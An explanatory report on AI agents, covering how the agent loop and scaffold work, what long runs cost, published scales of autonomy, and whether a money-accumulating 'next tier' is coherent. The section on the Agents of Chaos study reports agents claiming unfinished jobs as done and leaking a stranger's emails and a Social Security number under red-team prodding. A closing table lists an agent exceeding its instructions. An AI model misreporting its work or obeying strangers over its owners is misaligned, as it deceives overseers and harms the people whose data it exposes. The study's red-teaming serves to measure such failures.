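# Agent capability tiers: what would separate a next generation of AI agents from the current one

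## What AI agents are and what calling them a new tier claims

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. If asked why a program crashes, it will list likely causes. With access to a file system and a command line, the same model can open the program, change it, run it and check whether the crash has gone. Software engineers were the first to use agents in large numbers; by late 2026 agents also shop, answer customers and help with scientific research. Several companies and writers now describe a next tier of agents, which would act on their own and build up money, skill or standing instead of finishing tasks for a user. Whether that makes sense depends partly on how an agent works and what it costs to run.

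### The loop

*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition Willison settled on after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter. On each pass through the loop, the model reads its instructions and a record of everything that has happened so far. It then chooses an action and writes it as a tool call, a short structured request to do something such as run a command or open a file. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the software around it does that and adds the result to the record. The model then reads the longer record and chooses again. The loop ends when the model writes a reply that requests no tool.

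Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a small example in its developer manual. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts (tests are short programs that check whether other code works). The model first requests a test run, which shows three failures. It then requests the contents of auth.ts and the test file, and receives both. It edits auth.ts and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes a sentence reporting the fix and requests nothing further, and the run stops after four turns.

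A person chose the goal, but the model worked out which files to open and what the bug was. The tests then showed unambiguously that the agent had reached the goal. Many goals have no such clear sign of success. Anthropic warns that a request like "improve this codebase" can keep an agent going for a long time, and recommends a spending limit for agents in production. "Earn money" is also open-ended, with the added difficulty that the results may take weeks to arrive.

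### Scaffold and context window

The software around the model is called the scaffold. It gives the model its tools, memory and instructions, and it runs the loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that joins them to the model, while Anthropic prefers "harness". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for what builders assemble before the first request and "harness" for what runs afterwards. "Scaffold" in the broad sense covers both.

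The scaffold also enforces what the agent may do. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can choose between modes, which Anthropic describes in *How Claude Code works*. In one mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, it edits files freely but still asks before most commands. In a third, a separate classifier blocks risky actions, and the user gets few requests for approval. The model can be the same in all three, so capability (what an agent can do when it is free to try) can stay fixed while permission (what the responsible people let it do without asking) changes when the user presses a key. A report that agents have become "more autonomous" may describe a change in either one.

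The context window is the most text a model can take in at one call, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text often shorter than a word. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each call has to include the instructions, tool descriptions, earlier actions and results again. On a long job this text fills the window, but recall can worsen well before then. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the time of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, describes "context rot", in which models recall what is in the text less accurately as it grows longer, though some decline more gradually than others.

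Builders can work around the limit in several ways. The scaffold can have the model summarise the older part of the record and continue from the summary, though detailed early instructions may be lost. The agent can write notes to a file and read them back later. It can also hand parts of the job to subagents, which are further model runs with their own windows. Each may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a digest of one or two thousand. When a new session starts, only saved notes and standing instructions carry over. Unless someone retrains the model, an agent must therefore keep anything it builds up over months outside the window, in files, accounts or its reputation.

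### Why each step costs money

Model providers charge by the token, and an agent resends its whole record at every step. If the record starts at *c* tokens and grows by *a* tokens per step, the model reads a total of *nc* + *an*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* steps. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and adds 1,000 tokens per call, half of them its own output and half tool results. It will read 5.95 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models of late 2026, lists $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. At those rates the run would cost $49.60. What rescues the economics is caching: the provider stores the part of the record that has not changed and charges far less to read it again, $0.20 per million for this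 model. Leaving aside any fee for storing the text, the bill becomes:

| Part of the bill | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 109,000 | $8.00 | $0.87 |
| Input read again from the cache | 5,841,000 | $0.20 | $1.17 |
| Output | 50,000 | $40.00 | $2.00 |
| Whole run | 6,000,000 | | $4.04 |

Doubling the number of steps would raise the cost to about $10, two and a half times as much. This pattern agrees with the round-by-round breakdown of a coding run in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026). In that run, the cost of reading old context rose steadily and predictably, and the expensive rounds were those in which the agent brought in new material or wrote at length.

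These sums depend on the seller's pricing terms. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's record, prices cached text at a tenth of the fresh rate, while the rate for Fable 5.2 is a fortieth. At a tenth, the same run would cost $7.54. Prices do fall (the previous version, Fable 5.1, cost $10 and $50), but an agent that had to live on its earnings would have no control over what it was charged.

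Besides the model bill, the running cost includes tools, outside services and human checking. For small jobs the computing cost is trivial. The sample output in Anthropic's manual shows about three cents for a test-fixing run. But if someone paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes reviewing the 100-call run above, the checking costs $10 and the model $4. Lower token prices don't reduce the cost of checking, which falls only if people can safely check less.

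### What agents do in late 2026

The best agents now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 can work on loosely specified engineering problems for days and direct hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. This claim is based on Anthropic's own tests of a product it sells, but the general picture of agents doing long jobs and working in large teams is not disputed.

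Who these agents work for has changed much less. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic sampled about a million tool calls made by its customers' agents and had Claude classify them. Nearly half were for software engineering, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The figures cover one provider and date from last winter, so the share of supervised work may well be lower by now. A small group of the calls came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit with little apparent direction, although Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. If they were, agents' decisions were already earning or losing money, presumably the customers', though the data do not show whose it was.

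Consumer agents follow the same arrangement. The Straits Times' *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies* describes Muse, a free app from Meta that negotiates deals, completes purchases and makes phone calls for its user. The article predicts that households and firms will compete for the value such agents create, and it does not include the agents among the competitors. An agent acts for its principal, the person or organisation that sets its goal, pays its running costs, keeps the proceeds and answers for what it does.

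### The claim

A next tier would change that arrangement, though people who announce one mean different things by it. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, written for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) said that the next generation of agents "won't just advise – they'll act". They meant acting with money, since their agents would hold funds, trade, sell what they make and pay for their own computing. Existing agents could already act in other ways, as the one that repaired auth.ts did.

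D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, sets a threshold that money in a wallet would not meet. "If 2026 was the year of agents, 2027 will be the year of principals," he writes, defining a principal as a party that risks its own money and name and takes its own losses. He adds that ability is irrelevant, so his threshold is one of standing. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole market instead of the single agent, and describes an economic layer in which agents "transact and coordinate at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight".

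An agent can cross one of these lines without crossing the others. An agent with a Coinbase wallet and a spending cap can pay for things unaided, but whoever funded the wallet still bears every loss. A million shopping agents negotiating with a million sales agents would exceed what humans could oversee, even if each agent served a single owner faithfully and kept nothing.

Most of these writers have something to sell. The Coinbase text argues that agents need cryptocurrency payments, then presents a product that supplies them. D'Souza's essay appears on the website of Boardy, the AI company he works for. Tomašev and colleagues are from Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells models, but their paper launches no product. It proposes ways to design agent markets and warns of systemic risk. A commercial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, but it is a reason to check whether the evidence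 supports it. The headline figure in the Coinbase announcement, more than 50 million transactions over its payment protocol, doesn't show whether any agent made more than it cost to run.

Neither the current tier of AI agents nor the next has an accepted definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) found in *Defining AI Agents* that even the leading companies stress different properties. By OpenAI's definition, agents "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". If "on your behalf" is part of the meaning, software that worked for itself would not be an agent at all, let alone a higher tier of one. Anthropic's definition covers who directs the steps of the work, but not whom the work is for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that pursues goals "with little to no human oversight", which makes the first half of the next-tier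 claim already true of every agent. Willison considered adding to his definition that a user sets the goal, but left it out because agents already set goals for their subagents.

For the term to be useful, a "tier" must be a class of agents that a stated threshold separates from the class below, so that one could examine a particular agent and say which side it falls on. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's page uses the phrase "next generation of intelligence". That may be fair for a model, but as agents the two belong to the same class, because both work for a customer who pays the bill and owns the result.

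The claim has two parts. Agents of a later tier would act autonomously, with little or no human involvement, and they would accumulate value. To accumulate value, an agent would have to earn more than its full running cost, keep control of the surplus, and use it to earn more later. Neither part implies the other. An agent that checks a server every few minutes all year needs almost no human involvement, but it doesn't accumulate value. An agent whose owner approves every purchase might still build up a healthy balance and a list of loyal customers, though the agent probably wouldn't control them.

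Judging the claim requires answering several questions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. Where do the published scales of agent levels draw their lines, and could any of them accommodate an agent that keeps what it earns? How little human involvement counts as autonomy, and does an agent qualify if a person picked its goal or can cut off its budget? How long a task can an agent finish, and how often does it fail? Can it remember and learn across months of work? What would it have to gain and keep for value to accumulate? People have already put agents in charge of small businesses, and the results bear on all these questions. Can an agent legally own anything or be held liable for a debt? Could one cover its own costs without a subsidy, and could it spread? Finally, where is the threshold for a new tier, and has any agent crossed it?

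## Existing scales of agent levels and where they draw the lines

Researchers, companies and standards bodies have published many scales of levels for AI systems. A level may be a true tier or just a round number on a score. A true tier has to meet three conditions. Its threshold must be observable. It must include everything the tier below offers, since otherwise the numbers don't show an order. And crossing the threshold must bring a qualitative change, which can be a new use for the agent, a new risk, or a change in who is responsible for what it does.

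American pilot certificates meet all three. A commercial pilot may do everything a private pilot may, and may also fly for pay, which a private pilot generally may not. Candidates usually need 250 hours of flying. Anyone can check the certificate, and an employer can hire the commercial pilot to fly but generally not the private one, even though skill doesn't jump at the 250th hour.

Levels are an ordinal measure, so they rank agents without measuring the distances between them. The step from level 1 to level 2 may be trivial and the step from 3 to 4 enormous, so averaging levels makes little sense. The share of test tasks an agent solves and its bank balance are continuous measures, which thresholds can turn into levels. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) does this in a general form. Testers score an agent in several families of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and take its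 worst result in each. The agent reaches level *ℓ* if its score *F* in every family *f* satisfies *F*(*f*) ≥ *θ*(*f*, *ℓ*), where *θ* is the threshold for that family and level. If no threshold falls from one level to the next, an agent at level 3 has also passed level 2. Such a formula gives observable thresholds and a proper order, but it can't show that anything changes at a threshold.

### Lines drawn by who takes over

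Engineers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines remotely. The best-known descendant is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, which defines six levels by how the work of driving is divided between a person and a system.

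Level 0 is ordinary driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system does all the driving and monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person. If something fails, or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, the system brings it to a safe stop, for instance on the shoulder. A Level 5 system has no limit on conditions.

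In SAE International's levels of driving automation, Levels 3 and 4 differ in their fallback, meaning who or what takes over when the system cannot continue. This is a difference in kind, because a person may sleep in a Level 4 car but not in a Level 3 car. A feature that can pull over by itself in most conditions but sometimes needs the person to take over is Level 3, and SAE rules out calling it a partial Level 4 or a 3.5.

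According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a driving automation feature's level, so manufacturers assign it based on what they designed the feature to do. A driver who improperly falls asleep at Level 3 still counts as the person ready to take over. SAE International also calls the levels nominal, not ordinal, meaning that Level 4 need not be better or more sophisticated than Level 3. They are still ordered in one respect, since each level passes another part of the job to the system or lifts a restriction on it. The equivalent international document, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is under review, and work on a successor began in August 2023.

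Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, carried the fallback idea over to AI agents in banks and other financial firms. Their working draft of September 2026 has five tiers:

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, without acting | None needed, since a person does the work |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person |
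| T2 | Carries out several steps, but a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure or at set triggers | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Works without approval at the time, while software blocks actions outside set limits | The system, which moves to a tested safe state |

A further label, U, marks an agent whose limits or fallback nobody has specified.

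Hsu and colleagues base an agent's tier on how people supervise it in practice, whereas a car's SAE level depends on what the manufacturer intended and doesn't change if the driver falls asleep. Suppose a bank sets up a loan agent so that an officer must approve every write to the bank's records. If the log shows officers accepting everything by reflex, without edits or rejections, Hsu and colleagues class the agent as T3, one tier higher than its settings imply. The bank can also test the officers by inserting wrong proposals and counting how many they catch.

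A higher tier is not always more dangerous. Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose supervisor has stopped paying attention. They record what an agent may do on a separate axis of twelve action classes, from reading records to moving funds and creating more agents. On that axis alone, a fully autonomous agent that only reads is less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

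Mirsky's L0 to L5 scale, which *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies to a group of working agents, classifies agents by what they can do themselves. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks. An L3 agent must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person, rather than just get stuck and wait. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* sent email and ran shell commands unaided, yet they appeared to be only L2. Other scales use different criteria. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines its levels by the user's role, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) rates permission separately from capability.

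### Lines drawn by ability

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks AI systems by comparing them with people. It describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each rating applies to either a narrow set of tasks or a wide range of them. On this scale, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, was an Exceptional narrow system, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was an Emerging general one.

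A separate table ranks levels of autonomy, from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an agent. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but people may still choose to grant less.

A system's percentile depends on which tasks it is tested on, and Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of defining AGI, also finds the link between percentiles and levels underspecified, and notes the lack of a set procedure for revising the levels. A harder problem is that nothing obvious changes when a system moves from the 49th percentile to the 51st. Morris and colleagues do link levels to risks, such as job displacement at Expert, the 90th percentile. But a firm replaces its bookkeepers when software is good enough and cheaper, which might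 happen well below or well above that percentile.

Morris and colleagues last revised the paper in September 2025. The current text replaces "Virtuoso" with "Exceptional", but its example ratings still date from September 2023, so its "not yet achieved" rating for Competent AGI does not cover the models of late 2026.

In March 2026, a DeepMind group that again included Morris proposed something closer to a continuous measure. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring a system on ten faculties, such as memory, learning and social cognition, by the percentage of people it outperforms on each. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, a lower bar than skilled practitioners. The tests would cover the whole system, so a better scaffold could raise the score of an unchanged model. Some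 of the profiles the paper singles out as informative still rely on thresholds, including one above the median on all ten faculties and one at the 99th percentile on all ten.

OpenAI's five stages, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, classify AI by what it can be used for. Chatbots converse, reasoners solve problems about as well as a highly educated person, and agents spend days taking actions on a user's behalf. Innovators come up with new ideas, and organisations do the work of a whole organisation. The stages are easy to tell apart, but the reported descriptions include no measure of when a system has reached one. The order is also doubtful, because many businesses run for decades without inventing anything, and an AI might likewise do the work of an organisation without first becoming an innovator.

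### Profiles and numerical gates

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, gave up the single ladder. They grade an agent from 0 to 5 on autonomy, on efficacy (how much it can change its surroundings), on goal complexity and on generality. Efficacy combines the strength of an agent's effects with the kind of place it acts in: a simulation, a setting where humans carry out its suggestions, or the physical world. They graded four systems:

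| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matches or beats ChatGPT-3.5 in every column, so it ranks higher. Neither it nor the Waymo car ranks above the other, because the car has more autonomy and efficacy but less generality. The grades therefore give only a partial order, in which some pairs of agents can't be ranked. Adding up the columns would produce a full ranking, but only by arbitrarily treating one step of generality as equal to one step of autonomy. A profile can describe an agent well without placing it in a tier, and anyone who wants a tier has to say which combination of grades counts and why. The same is true of *ASTELD* (2026), which classifies agent platforms on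 six axes, including autonomy and human control.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) comes closest to setting exact thresholds. Its levels run from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-4, full AGI. AAI-2 is "Self-Improving AI", and an agent qualifies only if it keeps gaining capability per unit of resources for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. AAI-3 requires gains in several domains, at or above a rate that testers publish beforehand. But in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, which appeared a month later, AAI-2 means a broadly capable assistant with moderate autonomy and a short memory. Exact thresholds make it possible to sort agents consistently, but researchers still have to decide which differences deserve a level.

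### One agent on every scale

Suppose an agent runs an online shop that sells phone cases. A company owns the shop, put in $5,000 to start it, and keeps the profit. The agent chooses products, orders stock, sets prices, answers customers and issues refunds, all without anyone's approval. Software blocks single orders above $500. If refunds pass a set share of revenue, the software also stops new sales and then notifies the company, which has tested that the shutdown works. The agent is bad at recognizing when a task is beyond its ability, and it doesn't improve with experience.

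| Scale | Where the shop agent falls | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| SAE levels, by analogy | Level 4 | The system reaches a safe stop without a person, within limited conditions |
| Hsu and colleagues | T4 | Software enforces the limits, and the safe state has passed a test |
| Mirsky | L2 | The agent doesn't recognise its own limits |
| OpenAI | Agents or organisations | Whether a small shop counts as an organisation |
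| Morris and colleagues, performance | Unknown | How its results compare with those of skilled shopkeepers |
| Morris and colleagues, autonomy | Level 4 or 5 | Whether Level 5 requires knowing when to consult people |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy 4, efficacy 3, goal complexity 4, generality 3 | A judgement on each dimension |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* | AAI-1 | No self-improvement |

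The agent belongs both at the top of the finance tiers and in the lower half of Mirsky's scale. Hsu and colleagues allow any part of the system to supply the fallback, so a refund rule in the scaffold is enough. Mirsky's L3 depends on what the agent itself notices. A company insuring the shop would care most about the tested shutdown. Mirsky's criterion would be more useful to an owner who wanted to let the agent move into a new line of business that had no rules yet.

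The autonomy scale of Morris and colleagues has the same split within a single level. They call Level 5 "fully autonomous AI", which fits an agent that nobody supervises day to day. But they also say that such an AI knows when to consult humans, and the shop agent doesn't know this.

Other placements are uncertain because the scales were built for different cases. The grades on the four dimensions follow those that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave to similar systems. The agent works alone in set circumstances, like a Waymo car, and has many subgoals to balance, like Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its efficacy is hard to grade because it spends money directly but relies on people to pack and deliver the phone cases. To rate its performance, someone would have to give a sample of skilled shopkeepers the same capital and products, then compare the results.

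### Earning and owning

If the company instead let the profit build up in an account reserved for the agent, and the agent spent it on stock, advertising and its own model bill, the agent would be much closer to the next tier that D'Souza and others describe. It would still keep its place in every row of the table, because none of these scales has a level that an agent reaches by earning, owning or accumulating. Lassiter and Bent sort agent evaluations along five dimensions, none of them economic: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence.

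Morris and colleagues discuss a test from Mustafa Suleyman in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000. They like that the task is complex and set in the real world, but warn that aiming purely for profit could encourage harmful behaviour. They place Suleyman's idea at about the Competent level, so a tenfold return would not mark a separate tier on their scale. As they describe it, the test also doesn't account for the cost of running the AI or specify who keeps the money. Elsewhere, they list accumulating resources among the things some people fear AGI might do.

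The finance tiers allow agents to move money and place payouts in one of the irreversible action classes. Each agent's record must name an accountable owner, so an agent that belonged to nobody could not get a valid record. SAE International similarly leaves the purpose of a trip out of the driving task. Even if a robotaxi fleet selects its own destinations, it does so for purposes that a human dispatcher or dispatching company has defined.

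The omission makes sense because Morris and colleagues want to rate what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it. Otherwise, legal and social obstacles would affect the rating. By that principle, keeping a surplus cannot be a level of capability, because an unchanged agent would drop a level if a bank refused to open an account for it. A tier based on accumulation would therefore have to rate each deployed agent together with its accounts, credentials and owner. Hsu and colleagues already rate deployments, and would give the same product different ratings at two banks that configured it differently.

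### Whether smooth progress makes tiers arbitrary

A sceptic could argue that it would be more honest to publish the scores and drop the labels. AI systems improve by increments, and Morris and colleagues chose the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles from a continuous range. Two papers published a month apart could give the label AAI-2 to quite different systems.

That criticism is fair when a line is drawn through a score and little else changes at that point. It fails where a gradual change in one quantity causes an abrupt change in another. An agent's error rate may fall slowly for years until its owner stops keeping a person on call. Break-even is another such point, since an agent that goes from losing a dollar a day to making one no longer needs someone else's money to continue. Morris and colleagues add that progress between levels may be uneven, because a system that learns new skills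 could advance faster from then on. But this reply to the criticism doesn't depend on uneven progress, since the need for a backup person or a subsidy can end even if every input improves at a steady rate.

Break-even still has faults as a threshold. It depends on prices as well as on the agent. A cut in token prices like the one between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 could lift the shop agent above break-even, and more expensive advertising could push it back below. The shop might also earn a surplus in December and lose it in January, so someone would have to fix the accounting period in advance, much as the Kardashev-style scale fixes seven days. Another period would work nearly as well, but that arbitrariness is tolerable, as it is for pilots, who could just as reasonably be required to fly 240 hours.

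A more serious weakness is that a surplus may change very little by itself. Whether the agent made or lost money that month, the company that owns the phone-case shop has to deal with a faulty batch and can empty the account.

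## What it means for an agent to act autonomously

The word "autonomous" has at least four meanings, so two people could agree on what an agent does and what limits it has, and still disagree about whether it acts autonomously. Most people would call the agent in the phone-case shop autonomous because it orders stock and issues refunds without anyone's approval. Others might disagree because the company chose its line of business, capped its orders and can switch it off.

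Acting autonomously can mean that an agent is able to finish a job without help, that its owner allows it to work alone, that in practice it works for hours or weeks without anyone stepping in, or that it chooses its own goals.

The next-tier claim depends most on ability. An agent that builds up money over months will run into late suppliers and sudden price changes, and if a person has to rescue it each time, that person's judgement helped earn the money. The agent also needs permission to spend and sell, but an owner can grant that in seconds. Practice matters mainly as evidence of ability and permission. Choosing its own goals is the least necessary. An agent once told to make the shop grow could earn, save and reinvest for years without ever questioning that aim. It would have to pick subgoals, such as dropping a product that doesn't sell, but agents already do that whenever they plan.

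Some agents fall between picking subgoals and picking goals. Google's *Measuring What Matters with Jules* describes coding agents that look for what a team should work on without being given a defined task. If engineers fix several bugs about time-outs and unreliable network tests within a short period, the paper treats the fixes as serving one larger aim, such as making the test environment dependable, and checks whether an agent can find that aim by exploring the code. In a preliminary trial based on 705 bugs, a correct insight appeared among the agent's top five suggestions 33% of the time after two rounds of exploration and 57% after three. The agent proposes goals, but the goals still belong to the team because the engineers' fixes determine which proposals count as correct.

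### Autonomy as a design decision

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". They treat it as the developer's choice, because a developer can use the same model, tools and computer to build an agent that checks in constantly or one that never does. To illustrate this, they describe five versions of an agent that receives the same request, for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

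| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user does the research, while the agent suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code |
| L2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for advice; the user can comment or pause it |
| L4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
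| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report; the user can read its logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Even at L5, a user makes the request and can stop the agent. An agent can therefore be fully autonomous in this sense even if a person chose its goal and could cut off its budget.

Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A group of agents that supervise one another closely might therefore rank low on the scale even if no person checked on them for a week. People who aren't users don't affect the level. The workers who pack the phone cases don't make the shop agent less autonomous, and neither would an accountant it paid for advice. That seems right, since a shopkeeper who hires an accountant is still running the shop. But the next-tier claim depends on whether people have to supervise or rescue the system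 as a whole, much more than on whether one agent supervises another.

The same definition also helps in assessing risk. Some AI companies' safety frameworks have treated an agent's ability to generate revenue by itself as a sign of higher risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an L4 agent that needs only one click of approval from the user to earn money is about as risky as an L5 agent that can earn it without approval.

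Their proposed test of autonomy fits less well with the idea that autonomy is a design decision. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a threshold *T*, a standby user gives approvals, as at L4, then advice, as at L3, and so on down the scale. The agent's level is the one at which it reaches *T* with the least help. The result is useful, but it measures what the agent can do at least as much as what its developer decided. The same agent would be placed at a lower level if the tasks were harder, and even a weak agent would reach L5 if they were easy enough.

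*Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework that a group at ExxonMobil published in July 2026, gives every system separate ratings for capability and allowed autonomy. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, a system that can run an entire operation. Allowed autonomy runs from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only advises. At A3 it acts, but a person approves its actions or can reverse them. At A4 people set the goal and the limits without approving individual steps, and at A5 they set only policy. Reviewers rate capability first, and that rating caps the autonomy they can allow. They then choose a level at or below the cap where the risk is acceptable.

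The group applied this to two systems already in use. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out a repair from start to finish, which makes it C4, but the company keeps it at A3 because a bad repair could corrupt data downstream. The other helps engineers with about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is C3 and operates at A2, where it only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is installed down a well. The company could move the data system down to A2, or back up again, without reassessing its capability.

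### Knowing when to hand over

A test that counts finished tasks can miss an important ability, noticing that a task has become too difficult. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) includes this ability as a step on a scale adapted from the levels of vehicle automation. At L0, a factory arm repeats its motions even if the part is missing. At L1, a grammar checker suggests corrections for a person to accept. At L2, a robot vacuum cleans a room alone but needs help with new obstacles. At L3, a surgical robot can stitch a wound and calls a surgeon if it meets unexpected bleeding. At L4, a warehouse robot works continuously inside a fence, and supervisors can override it. Mirsky's example of L5 is a "digital agronomist" that manages planting and harvests without human oversight and revises its own long-term strategy.

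The vacuum stops because it is stuck, while the surgical robot has to call for help before it causes harm. This step from L2 to L3 matters more than an agent's average score to an owner who wants to leave the agent unattended. Mirsky's L5 agents may generate and revise goals, but they still have a "persistent mission", an objective they exist to achieve. Rejecting the mission would count as disobedience, so even the top level doesn't require an agent to choose its ultimate purpose.

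Mirsky also took part in *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 study that placed its agents at L2. The researchers gave each agent its own virtual machine, email account and files, along with unrestricted command-line access. Four of the named agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights anyone can download, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on the chat service Discord, and many tried to make them fail. This method can show that a weakness exists, but not how often it appears.

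The agents obeyed strangers too readily. One gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, and later the full text of nine. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, then disclosed the whole email, including the number, when asked for the message itself. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a job that the computer's state showed was unfinished. The agents resisted some attacks, including a request to help forge emails, but they repeatedly failed to defer to their owners, which is part of why they stayed at L2.

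The agents also showed little initiative. Their scaffold, the open-source program OpenClaw, woke them every 30 minutes to check whether anything needed attention, so an agent could have written a plan and worked on it a little each time. The agents rarely did this. Even one that the researchers had told to act autonomously asked for detailed instructions instead. The wake-up mechanism was faulty for part of the study, which may explain some of the passivity, but the researchers saw no such self-directed work after they repaired it.

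The ExxonMobil group notes that some people might consider OpenClaw close to C5, the top of its capability scale. This is hard to reconcile with the L2 rating, since C5 requires a system to monitor itself and adapt. A scaffold that runs day and night with wide access probably makes an agent look more capable than it is. Newer models have since replaced both models in the study, so its L2 rating describes the agents of early 2026.

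### How much people leave to agents

The most detailed records of how agents are used in practice come from Claude Code. In a study of agent use, Anthropic measured how long the agent worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

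That rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that something besides ability drove it, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". This is plausible, but the curve could also be smooth if users took weeks to trust each new model with longer jobs. Turn length is also a flawed measure because an agent that learns to do the same work in half the time will seem less autonomous.

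Experienced users let the agent run without approving its actions in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. Yet they interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. Whether autonomy appears to grow with experience therefore depends on whether one counts approvals or interruptions.

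Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. An agent at Mirsky's L3 would do something like this, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as done, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work. The split depended partly on the user. An expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions and a novice's five, and the gap persisted when Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind and value. The number of actions per prompt therefore depends on the user as well as the agent. The sample excludes sessions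 that ran without a person typing, which are a substantial share of use, so overall autonomy was probably higher.

### Hard cases

| Case | Able to work alone? | Allowed to? | Does so in practice? | Chooses its own goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | At one simple job | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fixed-rule trading program | Until something unforeseen happens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong agent that asks before each purchase | Perhaps | No | No | No |
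| Weak agent left alone | No | Yes | Yes | Subgoals only |
| Agent that exceeds its instructions | At least for the forbidden step | No | Until someone stops it | Not necessarily |

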